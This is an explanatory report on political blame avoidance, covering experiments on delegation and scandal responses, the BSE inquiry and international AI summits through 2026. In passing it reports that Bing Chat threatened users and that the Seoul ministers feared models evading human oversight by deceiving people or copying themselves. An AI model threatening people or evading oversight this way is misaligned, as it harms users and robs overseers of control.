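*Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) describes an experiment in which the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes, whereas a real delegate can choose differently. First players who acted selfishly through this intermediary were still punished less, and earned more, than those who acted directly. The intermediary was punished more than when the first player chose an unfair outcome directly. This extra punishment disappeared when the intermediary could only set off a random draw between the outcomes. The intermediary seems to attract blame only by making some choice, even a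 meaningless one.

In politics, this could mean that a minister who limits a regulator's budget and legal powers so tightly that it has only bad options could still shift some of the blame to it. The experiments don't show that this would work on voters, who have party loyalties and can read in newspapers who set the budget.

### Blaming the European Union for bank failures

A study of bank supervision tests blame avoidance in a setting closer to national politics. After the European banking crisis of 2010–12, governments transferred some supervision of large banks to the European Union. In the working paper *Bank-Supervision in the EU and Blame Attribution in Germany* (2025), Sadeh, Bitton and colleagues asked whether this transfer lets a government escape blame when banks fail.

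In a conjoint experiment, 1,724 adults in Germany compared invented political parties whose features varied at random. Each participant saw eleven pairs of parties, and the main test used eight of them. Participants could support either party or neither. Each party had nine features, including whether it was in government, its position on the EU, whether taxpayers had paid for a bank bailout, and whether German or EU authorities supervised the banks. If delegation shifts blame, a governing party should lose less support over a bailout when EU authorities supervise the banks.

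Sadeh and colleagues found no evidence that putting the EU in charge of a bailout reduces blame for a governing party. In their statistical model, a taxpayer-funded bailout lowered the party's score by 0.119 when German authorities were in charge. The score fell by a further 0.075 when the EU was mostly or entirely in charge, whereas the blame-shifting hypothesis predicts a smaller loss. This further drop was not statistically significant.

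These scores come from a probit model, which converts a score into a probability of support. When the probability is near 50 per cent, a change of 0.1 in the score moves it by about 4 percentage points. A bailout under German supervision therefore reduced support for the governing party by at most about 5 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives the loss from a bailout as 12 to 18 per cent, which appears to come from reading the scores as percentages. After conversion, that range is at most about 5 to 7 percentage points. The abstract also describes the loss as worse when the EU dominates supervision, but the average result does not support this.

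The experiment does not rule out a modest benefit either. At the favorable end of the confidence interval, EU supervision would offset about a quarter of the loss from a bailout. If EU supervision includes only cases where the EU has sole responsibility, it could offset somewhat more than half.

A bigger difficulty is that participants hardly singled out the government, so it had little special blame to shift. A taxpayer-funded bailout reduced support for parties in general, but large governing parties lost only about half as much as the rest. Sadeh and colleagues suggest that people who had most to lose from a bank's collapse may have approved of the rescue.

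The paper also looks for effects in 24 groups of participants, divided by traits such as age, class and education. The extra loss under EU supervision was significant in only two groups, older people and those who considered themselves high-class, and only at the 10 per cent level, the weakest conventional threshold. Chance alone would produce about two such results in 24, so neither deserves much weight.

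The result is stronger for Eurosceptic parties in government, which lost significantly more support after a bailout when the EU supervised the banks. The most extreme of them lost the most. Sadeh and colleagues think these parties' voters are angry with them for going along with the transfer of power. Delegating to a body that a politician's own supporters dislike gives those supporters a second reason to be angry, and distrust of private contractors could have the same effect in England.

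Sadeh and colleagues chose Germany as a hard case because its national bank supervisor is already independent of the government, so Germans may have less reason than other Europeans to blame ministers for a bank failure. The negative result is therefore weaker evidence about countries where ministers are closer to the banks, although a positive result would have been impressive. The profiles also stated only who supervised the banks, whereas a politician looking for a scapegoat would accuse Brussels of negligence.

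### What leaders say once blame arrives

By the time a scandal breaks, it is usually too late to delegate, so leaders have to rely on what they say. Hood and colleagues measured the effect of leaders' responses in four scandals over the personal conduct of heads of government: Bill Clinton in the United States, Tony Blair in Britain, Bertie Ahern in Ireland and Jean Chrétien in Canada. They scored newspaper articles from 0 (neutral) to 5 (most critical), added up each day's scores, and compared press blame after 106 responses by leaders or their staff with press blame when neither had responded.

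Taken together, the responses did not significantly change blame the next day, and blame was slightly higher on the second day. Responses that came from the leader personally, as a quotation or public statement, were followed by a fall of 1.75 points the next day and 1.87 the day after. Personal statements accepting responsibility were followed by the largest falls, of 6.05 and 3.94 points. Personal denials that there was a problem lowered blame only on the second day, by 2.71 points.

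Their model shows what this means for a bad day in the press. It predicts that

blame today = 0.81 + 0.55 × blame yesterday + the effects of any responses on the previous two days

If press blame stands at 20 and the leader stays silent, the model predicts that it will fall to about 12 the next day and 7 the day after, because scandals fade anyway. If the leader personally accepts responsibility on the first day, the model predicts that blame will fall faster, to about 6 and then almost 0.

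These estimates rest on few cases. Of the 22 admissions of responsibility by leaders or their staff, 15 came from the Clinton scandal. Of the 21 responses that admitted a problem but denied responsibility, 20 came from the Chrétien scandal. The finding that such denials raised press blame by 3.06 points two days later therefore comes almost entirely from one Canadian scandal. The leaders also chose when to speak. If they tended to admit responsibility when journalists were running out of new material, some of the drop in blame that the model attributes to the admissions would have happened anyway.

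Public opinion also doesn't always follow blame in the press. Clinton's approval rating peaked during the impeachment proceedings, and polls suggested that many Americans distinguished his private conduct from his public role. A politician worried about the next election might reasonably care more about polls than press coverage.

Survey experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides what the leader says. Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, found that executives who accept responsibility after something goes wrong keep more public support than those who deflect it onto others. This matches the pattern in the four scandals, although public support is a broader measure than blame. People can think a leader was responsible and still admire the leader for admitting it.

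Having someone else announce an unfair decision can increase punishment. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott used a game in which either the person who had divided some money or a spokesperson told the recipients about the division. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson announced an unfair division. Spokespersons tended to express regret, while decision makers more often explained why the choice was necessary. Recipients seem to have taken the regret as an attempt to shift blame.

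These results and the finding that delegation reduces blame can both be true, because they concern different acts. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, someone else actually made the decision. A spokesperson only announces a decision, and a leader who deflects blame after a failure may offer only an accusation. People seem more willing to accept an arrangement for sharing responsibility than an excuse. That would favor politicians who delegate before a disaster over those who look for someone to blame afterwards.

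### Delay and issues that never come up

None of these experiments directly tests delay or agenda limitation. Agenda limitation is hard to study in a survey because asking people about an issue brings it to their attention. In the closest comparison, blame was lowest when the Normaltown notice left out who ran the repairs. This suggests that politicians benefit when people don't think about who is in charge. But all the participants had just seen photographs of the damage, while a politician who limits the agenda tries to keep people from noticing the problem at all.

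The scandals give some indirect evidence about waiting. A little over half of one day's press blame carried over to the next, so a leader who said nothing could expect the coverage to die down unless something new came out. Blair's party had received a large donation from the head of Formula 1 motor racing, a sport his government had exempted from a ban on tobacco advertising. Blair at first wanted to ignore the outcry, but his communications chief, Alastair Campbell, argued for a response, and Blair eventually apologized on television for how the government had handled the matter. Postponing a decision about a danger differs from staying silent during a scandal, because the danger continues while the government waits.

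Public inquiries combine delay with buck-passing. James and colleagues cite earlier research that found inquiries ordered by ministers shifted blame to agencies in some circumstances. This finding cannot show whether the ministers benefited from the delay or from the inquiry's authority to hold someone else responsible.

An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers might tell all participants that a dam had failed, but randomly vary whether they read that the minister had rejected repairs, ordered a further survey, or never discussed repairs. If ordering the survey attracted much less blame than rejecting repairs, delay would protect ministers even after the harm had occurred. The researchers could also vary whether the survey had any real chance of finding something new.

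### Whether voters reward prevention

Politicians who prevent a disaster avoid blame for it but may get no credit. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared American election returns with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but not for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage.

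If voters reward disaster relief more than preparedness, a government that wants votes has an incentive to spend too little on preparedness and a great deal on relief. Families whose houses flood know who sent the relief cheque, but those whose houses stayed dry because of a new flood wall may never think about it.

Voters who reward relief spending but not preparedness aren't necessarily short-sighted. Most of them cannot tell whether a preparedness programme reduced a real danger or paid a contractor for something useless, and if they rewarded all such spending, politicians could call almost anything prevention. Relief is easier to check because the damage and the money are both visible. Voters may also not know how much their government spends on preparedness, in which case publicity could change how they vote. Governments don't choose at random where to spend, so election returns are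 weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

Evidence that voters don't reward preparedness also doesn't show how they treat a government that ignored a specific warning. James and colleagues cite research on English local government which found that voters punished incumbents more for relatively low performance than they rewarded them for relatively high performance. If voters responded the same way here, a minister could get no credit for repairing the dam but lose many votes if it failed after the engineers' letter. The main electoral reason to repair it would then be to avoid blame.

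### Rare, severe and uncertain risks

Potholes are visible, common and seldom disastrous, whereas dam failures and serious accidents involving frontier AI are rare, often disastrous and hard to see coming. Until people see harm, they have nothing to blame anyone for, so the protection that delegation gives after a failure is little evidence of whether the issue will attract attention beforehand.

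James and colleagues note that the severity of an outcome affects blame, so a small reduction in blame measured for damaged roads might disappear after a catastrophe that kills people. Sadeh and colleagues expect that governments will be unable to hide who was responsible for bank supervision, because failure is so costly that voters will demand a scapegoat. That demand could make delegation more useful to politicians, because they can blame the regulator, or less useful, because people may ask who set the regulator up. The German experiment doesn't strongly support either possibility.

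The bank experiment is closer to frontier AI than the street repairs are, since bank and AI supervision are both technical, few voters can judge them, and failures could be damaging. But after an AI accident, the company that built the system would probably be an obvious culprit. In Normaltown, politicians chose the contractor and paid for the work. A government that had only failed to regulate an AI company would be less directly involved, so the company might take more of the blame than a road contractor does. This is a guess, and a record of earlier warnings would make it harder for the government to avoid blame.

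Party loyalty may matter more than any of these arrangements. Research on Hurricane Katrina, which James and colleagues cite, found that learning officials' parties led people to blame those from the opposing party for the failures in New Orleans. Nobody in Normaltown knew which party ran the local government, but many voters in a real disaster would, and some would have decided whom to blame before they learned who was formally in charge.

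The four scandals are the least relevant to this kind of risk. They concerned the leaders' own behaviour, so the leaders could not easily blame anyone else, and a personal apology could plausibly end the matter. A leader who apologized for ignoring a warning before hundreds of people died might instead face demands to resign.

Despite these differences, the street experiment gives a rough idea of how much delegation might change a politician's decision. In the invented calculation about acting or waiting, delegation cut perceived responsibility from 0.8 to 0.25. This raised the threshold, the probability of harm below which the politician does better to wait, from 7.5 to 24 per cent. In the street experiment, delegation to an in-house unit cut blame from 80.60 to 76.44, or by about 5 per cent. The same proportional cut in the calculation would lower responsibility to about 0.76 and raise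 the threshold only to 7.9 per cent, which would hardly ever change the decision.

Politicians act on the blame they expect, though, and may expect delegation to protect them far more than this. *The politics of distributing blame and credit* (Schonhage, Baekgaard and Geys, 2024) surveyed 1,073 local politicians in Norway about good and poor results in primary schools. The politicians mostly held school staff responsible for both, but they were keen to attribute poor results to higher levels of government, especially when another party governed there. Their answers don't show whether voters would have believed them. Politicians who overestimate how well delegation protects them could therefore put off dealing with a danger and still get most of the blame after a disaster.

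## How to tell blame avoidance from honest caution

A politician may overestimate how well delay protects them and still have delayed for some other reason. Suppose a government promises a law on frontier AI and then puts it off for a year. The minister may fear the blame the law would bring, or may honestly not know whether the danger is real. Lobbying, rivalry with China, dislike of regulation and a lack of public interest could all lead to the same delay.

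### What else could explain the wait

Officials who are really uncertain about a danger want to learn more about it. They pay for research, ask companies for test results, and have some idea which findings would change their minds.

Officials who oppose early regulation on principle behave differently. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, discusses the libertarian writer Adam Thierer, who wants governments only to enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards for AI. A minister who agrees with him has no reason to fund a study first. They probably took the same view of other technologies before anyone warned about AI, so their old speeches and votes are worth checking.

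If lobbying explains a delay, the duties that companies dislike should be delayed while the ones they don't mind take effect on time. But lobbying is hard to separate from fear of blame, because a company that threatens to move its offices abroad is also threatening the minister with blame for the lost jobs.

Rivalry with China gives a government a reason to drop rules that slow down its own companies, but not to neglect measures that would help against China and burden those companies little, such as standards for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. If a government cites China but neglects these measures too, rivalry is at best part of the explanation.

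Voters may also be asking for something else. Parliaments have time for few bills, so a bill that nobody demands easily loses its place, even if no one is deliberately limiting the agenda. Most delays probably have several of these causes.

### Five tests

Five questions help to narrow the explanations down.

1. Did the government pay for the evidence it said it was waiting for?
2. Did it name a date or a trigger for deciding?
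3. Did the body that received the task also receive the power to act?
4. Did the stated reason survive when the facts changed?
5. Do records or testimony show concern about blame?

The question about evidence is the easiest to answer because budgets are usually public. If a minister says that the science is too uncertain and then cuts the budget of the laboratory studying it, uncertainty is a poor explanation for the delay. A small grant can be a token gesture, so the amount has to bear some relation to the cost of the research. A minister who openly opposes regulation also fails this test, but for reasons unrelated to blame.

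Without a set date or trigger for acting, a government can keep answering "not yet" indefinitely. Winter and Bullock recommend if-then commitments, which are rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. But politicians also use triggers to avoid blame, as they do with automatic pension cuts, and they can cancel a trigger later. A trigger therefore shows that the government planned to stop waiting at some point, but it doesn't show that its motives were good.

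A body that has a task but no power can take the blame for a danger it cannot reduce. But politicians can also avoid blame by giving a body real power. The commissions that closed American military bases had a great deal of power, and they were created in large part to spare legislators the blame.

It also helps to know who chose the body's members and what they could discuss. *Bespoke science* (Koppl, Pronin and colleagues, 2025) examines how six governments organized scientific advice during the Covid-19 pandemic. It argues that politicians in a crisis prefer temporary committees to permanent agencies because they can pick the members, define the task and dissolve the committee if it becomes awkward. The committee makes the policy look more legitimate and can serve as a scapegoat if the policy fails. In 1970 Elmer Staats, the head of the US government's audit office, told a congressional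 hearing that agencies tended to hand any "hot potato" to an advisory group. Representative Monagan added that officials could choose outsiders who sympathized with their views.

Koppl and colleagues expected governments to control such committees by narrowing either their membership or their task. They found that the most important committees consisted of epidemiologists and other health specialists, while committees with a broader membership had limited mandates. But governments might also choose epidemiologists because they need expertise on the epidemic. The researchers admit that their case studies are weak evidence about causes, so a narrow committee is only a reason to look further.

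The question about stated reasons needs some history. Suppose a minister says that no law is necessary because companies test their models carefully, and a company then discloses that its tests missed a serious danger. The minister might now support a law, or explain why the disclosure changes nothing. If the minister instead finds a new reason for the same delay, and later a third one, the stated reasons probably never decided the matter. (People do sometimes have three good reasons and mention only one.)

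These four questions mostly show whether waiting was a serious way to deal with the danger. Only records and testimony are direct evidence of motive, and they usually become available last.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the answers can prove. Suppose that fear of blame and honest uncertainty are equally likely explanations at the start. Suppose also that 80 per cent of governments that fear blame name no trigger, and that 50 per cent of honestly uncertain governments name none either, because a sensible trigger is difficult to choose. If a government names no trigger, the probability that it feared blame rises from 50 per cent to 80 / (80 + 50), or about 62 per cent.

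Suppose instead that investigators search the files, and that memos in which a minister worries about blame turn up in 20 per cent of cases where the motive is fear of blame and in 5 per cent of the others. Finding a memo raises the probability that the motive is fear from 50 per cent to 20 / (20 + 5) = 80 per cent. Finding none lowers it only to 80 / (80 + 95), or about 46 per cent. Officials who fear blame have a good reason not to write it down, so finding no memo proves very little. The five answers are also not independent, because a government that funds no research will probably name no trigger either, whatever its motive.

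### Mad cow disease in Britain

The files are open on one well-known case of official caution, the British government's handling of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. BSE is a fatal brain disease that spread among British cattle through feed containing recycled animal protein. The government long considered the risk to people remote. On 20 March 1996 it announced that BSE had probably passed to humans, as a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD).

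A public inquiry into BSE, led by the judge Lord Phillips, began work in January 1998. Its *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) reported that more than 80 people, most of them young, had died of the human form of the disease or were probably dying. The inquiry published all its supporting evidence with the report, so outsiders could check its conclusions against the documents.

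The government does fairly well on evidence. Britain's CJD surveillance unit identified the new variant, and the inquiry found that scientists had linked it to BSE as early as was reasonably possible. *Following that Whitehall herd instinct* (Farrar and Davis, 2000) attributes the long wait before the 1996 announcement to the difficulty of the science.

The question about dates and triggers fits the BSE case badly, because ministers took precautions rather than simply waiting. They did so in case BSE could infect people, though they thought it probably couldn't. The inquiry called these measures sensible but found that officials had not always introduced them in time or enforced them properly.

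The government's use of expert committees is harder to judge. The inquiry found that the government sought and followed independent scientific advice, sometimes when it could have decided faster and better by itself. The inquiry attributed this to the government being anxious to act in the best interests of human and animal health, although it looks like buck-passing from the outside.

Sir Richard Southwood, who chaired the first working party on BSE, testified that the agriculture ministry's top official, Sir Derek Andrews, had told him he hoped the group's recommendations would not increase public spending. Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998) reported that Andrews said no record supported this. If Southwood remembered correctly, the ministry put pressure on its experts in order to save money, which is a different motive from avoiding blame.

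The government does worst on the question about stated reasons. Officials had expected BSE to behave like scrapie, a disease of sheep, but new research gradually cast doubt on this. The BSE Inquiry found that the government had not concealed the research, but had not told the public of any change in the perceived likelihood that people could catch BSE. The government kept saying that beef was safe to eat, sometimes without adding that this depended on the precautions being properly observed.

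This omission may have done practical harm, because the reassurance probably weakened the precautions it relied on. Nobody had told the people enforcing the precautions that human lives might depend on them, and the inquiry found that the belief that BSE was no threat to human life had affected how rigorously officials carried out the measures.

The inquiry's key conclusions state that the government did not lie, that it believed the risk was remote, and that it was preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. They call the campaign of reassurance a mistake but contain no finding that ministers were protecting themselves. They also reject the suspicion that the agriculture ministry had a policy of favoring farmers over consumers. In a passage that The Independent quoted, the report describes people who could see objectively that there was a potential risk but felt "in their heart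 of hearts" that it would never happen.

Journalists read the same report less kindly. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says* described a government that had misled the public for years to prevent panic and protect beef exports. The two accounts are compatible, because someone who wants to prevent an overreaction may be trying to spare the public needless fear, to save farmers from ruin, or to save ministers from blame for either. The inquiry's task was to judge whether the official response was adequate given what people knew at the time. It could do this without separating those motives, so the lack of a finding about fear of blame does not show that nobody felt any.

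The main lesson is that a government can keep giving an outdated reason because it sincerely believes it. Even a large inquiry with access to the files attributed the failure mostly to mistaken belief. Outsiders who have only speeches and press releases should be even slower to conclude that a government was afraid of blame.

### The dispute over waiting for evidence on AI

The Independent also quoted the inquiry's advice for the next new disease: "Uncertainty can justify action". Researchers disagree about how far this applies to AI. In 2024 the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence for risks before adopting "highly committal" policies, meaning ones that are hard to reverse.

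Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that such a standard can keep the evidence from appearing. AI companies carry out or fund much of the research, and they choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why Bing Chat, its 2023 chatbot, had threatened some users. Harms that are hard to measure are studied less, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no data until it happens. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded on its tenth launch, nine successful launches had helped persuade engineers that they could neglect safety warnings.

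Casper and colleagues also accuse industries of using calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They print three quotations without names, from a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter opposing an AI bill. The quotations are hard to tell apart, but this is weaker evidence of deliberate delay than it seems, because an honest scientist with poor data would also ask for more data.

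Testimony is better evidence, and some exists for tobacco. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, had helped the company deny the urgency of the health risks. After leaving, he wrote that a demand for scientific proof is always "a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues offer no comparable testimony about AI. They point out that five of the seventeen people in Bommasani's group had company ties that their article did not disclose. Readers should know about those ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong, and Casper and colleagues themselves warn against drawing conclusions from quotations out of context.

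Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their AI systems, while process regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone requiring developers to register new models or report accidents, because those requirements produce the missing evidence.

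Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this kind, including independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. In their table for February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, while Britain had adopted one, a government institute that studies AI risks.

Critics might object that reporting duties will lead to heavier rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers that heavier rules were needed. That depends on policymakers reading the information sensibly, and one frightening incident report could just as well produce a hasty law. Without reports, though, legislators would still react to accidents and would know less about them.

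Winter and Bullock defend holding back substantive rules for now. They argue that governments are bad at predicting technology, and that early rules are hard to undo. Their example is a 1992 American law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. But they support waiting only if governments use the time to become capable of regulating. They want reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, official testing of models and much better pay for technical staff, because building this capacity takes years.

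Winter and Bullock would spend an almost unlimited amount on measures to address AI. They reason that AI might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being useless would be worth the money. This argument is too broad, because it would justify nearly any programme with a slim chance of helping and offers little guidance on choosing between programmes. Still, it means that the essay can't be used as an excuse for doing nothing. Britain's AI Security Institute receives roughly ten times as much money as its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even this is far too little.

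Winter and Bullock are vaguer about when the waiting should end. They accept that substantive rules could become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and dire risks to public safety are appearing, but they don't specify what would count as either. They mention that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that a company could probably have legally released a similar model to the public without warning. They use this to argue for whistleblower protection, though some readers would take it as a sign that the time for substantive rules had come.

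Acting early can also make later warnings less believable. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) says advocates tried to interest politicians in AI by warning that it could help people develop dangerous pathogens. The advocates mostly hedged their claims, but their audience remembered the frightening scenarios without the hedges. When studies then suggested that AI's biological risks at the time were limited, some of the advocates lost credibility. Leicht adds that rules against future dangers have the usual political drawback of immediate costs and delayed benefits.

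He relies on his own observation of the policy debate and did not survey the politicians concerned. Two quiet years also don't refute a warning that something might happen within ten, but politicians may treat it as refuted, and that is enough for his argument. He thinks advocates should have concentrated on government institutes that can test AI systems, because these met little opposition and could speak with authority once the dangers became more concrete. He concedes that his case is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, with no smaller accidents first.

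People who disagree about regulation agree that governments should build the capacity to test AI systems. None of their positions supports a government that says it is waiting for evidence but doesn't pay for that capacity.

They differ more over compulsory reporting, which matters because a trigger is useless if nobody can tell when it has been reached. If a law imposes strict security rules once a model can carry out a cyberattack on its own, someone has to test for that ability and tell the government the result. If reporting is voluntary, the company decides whether to disclose a result that would subject it to the rules.

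## The international AI summits since 2023

In May 2024, at the second of four international AI summits, held in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on triggers of this kind. They hoped to define the point at which a frontier model would pose a severe risk unless someone took precautions. Less than two years later, at the fourth summit, in New Delhi, 87 countries endorsed a declaration that does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

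### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

Britain hosted the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and both the United States and China took part. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

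The declaration was not binding. Governments resolved to identify and understand the risks together and to act on them "as appropriate", with policies that could differ by country. They gave companies developing frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they would measure and reduce the dangers. That division of responsibility is reasonable because the companies build the models, but it also gives governments someone to blame later.

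The declaration also records a warning that the governments wrote themselves, so after an accident none of them could claim that it had not been warned.

The second meeting was called simply the AI Seoul Summit. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces its three texts. On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the EU named innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. On the second day, ministers from the larger group described severe risks in much more detail than anyone had at Bletchley Park. They said a model might give non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

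The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, with the "ambition" of developing proposals before the next summit, in France. No other summit text comes as close to naming both a trigger and a date. But the ambition was not binding, and a threshold does little unless a government has also said what it will do when a model crosses it. The greater detail may have deterred China from signing. According to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement.

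### Two refusals in Paris

France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and concentrated on the economy. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that France announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign.

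The American government reportedly thought the declaration put too much emphasis on multilateralism, and disliked its references to inclusivity and diversity. Vice President JD Vance criticized "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech at the summit and argued that restrictions would paralyze a promising technology. The government may have been wrong about the danger, but it opposed early regulation publicly, which is the opposite of keeping an issue off the agenda.

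Britain's objection was almost the opposite. Its government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. PYMNTS reported a slightly different account from a British government source, who said the declaration contained specific wording that Britain had been unable to change.

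Five months later the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) repeated the official explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. She added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

### The G7 and New Delhi

In June 2025 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, points out that the word "safety" does not appear in it. Diplomacy could explain the missing word, because some American Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, but the statement mostly left out the subject as well. The leaders' main concerns were the strain on power grids and the risk that people would be excluded from AI's benefits. They did not mention AI-assisted biological threats or fraud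 with faked images. Two years earlier, the G7 had produced a voluntary code of conduct that covered testing models for biological dangers.

India then hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund as endorsers. Other counts range from 88 to 91, possibly because some endorsements came late. The declaration has seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency and affordable access to AI, and uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

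| Summit | Who signed | Severe risk | What they agreed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | "Catastrophic" harm possible | Cooperate, and act "as appropriate" |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Help with weapons; evading human oversight | Aim to propose risk thresholds before Paris |
| Paris, 2025 | 61 countries and blocs, without the US and Britain | Too little on national security, in Britain's view | Nothing binding |
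| New Delhi, 2026 | 87 countries and two organizations, including the US, Britain and China | Not mentioned | Take part in voluntary initiatives |

Britain's decision to sign the New Delhi declaration is hard to reconcile with its refusal to sign the one in Paris. One of the New Delhi declaration's seven themes is "Secure and Trusted AI", but its only statement about the dangers is that a better understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. It does not address national security or propose rules for global governance, so any objection to the Paris declaration on those grounds applies to this one too.

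The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft circulated to EU members nine days before the endorsement, already contains the same passage on security, so Britain was not surprised by a late change. The British government may have decided that a second refusal would achieve nothing, or it may have objected in Paris to some other wording, as the unnamed source suggested. Either way, the reason it gave in public does not explain both decisions.

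The American decisions are easier to reconcile. The New Delhi declaration omits the words "inclusive" and "diversity", mentions respect for national sovereignty, and supports industry-led voluntary measures. A government with the objections the Americans reportedly had in Paris could sign it comfortably.

### Leaving the evidence to scientists

The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned. The report, written by an international group of researchers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarizes the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what might go wrong, but makes no specific policy recommendations. In Seoul the leaders said they intended to use such assessments to guide their policies "where appropriate".

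The report would be a poor way for ministers to pass the buck to experts. Unlike the American base-closing commissions, the scientists who write it decide nothing, so a minister cannot blame them for a policy. The report also makes it harder for ministers to plead ignorance.

The report's lack of recommendations is convenient for politicians, because if the scientists had called for a particular law, every government that supported the report would have had to accept or reject it in public. But there are good reasons to omit recommendations. Governments with different legal systems would probably never agree on them, and readers who disliked a proposed law might stop trusting the evidence. The United Nations' climate panel also avoids prescribing policies, for much the same reasons.

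The UN now also has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Chatham House, a London think tank, doubts that they can do much on their own, because the UN generally cannot overrule governments on technology and seeking consensus tends to weaken its agreements.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China brought severe AI risk back into diplomacy in bilateral talks in September 2026. After President Donald Trump received President Xi Jinping at the White House, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American government calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". The announcement followed weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater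 Cooperation On AI* (2026).

Kraus recalls that President Joe Biden had already reached an agreement with Xi on limiting AI in nuclear decisions, and that senior officials from the two countries had held talks on AI in Geneva.

Chatham House had argued that enforceable agreements were politically impossible for both countries, because the United States had no reason to restrain its own industry through a treaty and China could not let outsiders inspect confidential models. The new dialogue requires neither treaty limits on industry nor outside inspections. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. But in September, Trump had said he was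 reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

An alert channel is useful only if companies tell their own governments about incidents.

The two governments did set a date for their next exchange, which the White House gave as "by November 2026" and Beijing as "in November". Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, a meeting that Bessent had said would advance the dialogue. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state outlet Global Times. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use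 AI.

The presidents discussed AI before the end of November. It is not clear whether officials also held the promised exchange, or whether the two governments count the Shenzhen meeting as that exchange. Disputes over chips continued. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected.

### A narrower agenda or a wider one

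The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) says that India "widened the lens" from frontier risks to economic growth and social inclusion. There is a good case for this reading. Governments had already mentioned the digital divide and the needs of developing countries at Bletchley Park. Chatham House observes that many countries in the Global South depend on the United States or China for AI and care more about access to it than about writing their own rules. Such a country might gain from a declaration about access, but has little influence over the safety of models built in California.

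The New Delhi declaration and the G7 statement both narrowed the agenda on severe risk, whatever else they added. Governments didn't have to drop that subject to add others. In Seoul they gave innovation and inclusivity as much prominence as safety and still described severe risks in detail. A wider agenda is even less able to explain the G7 statement, because the G7 has no poorer members to accommodate.

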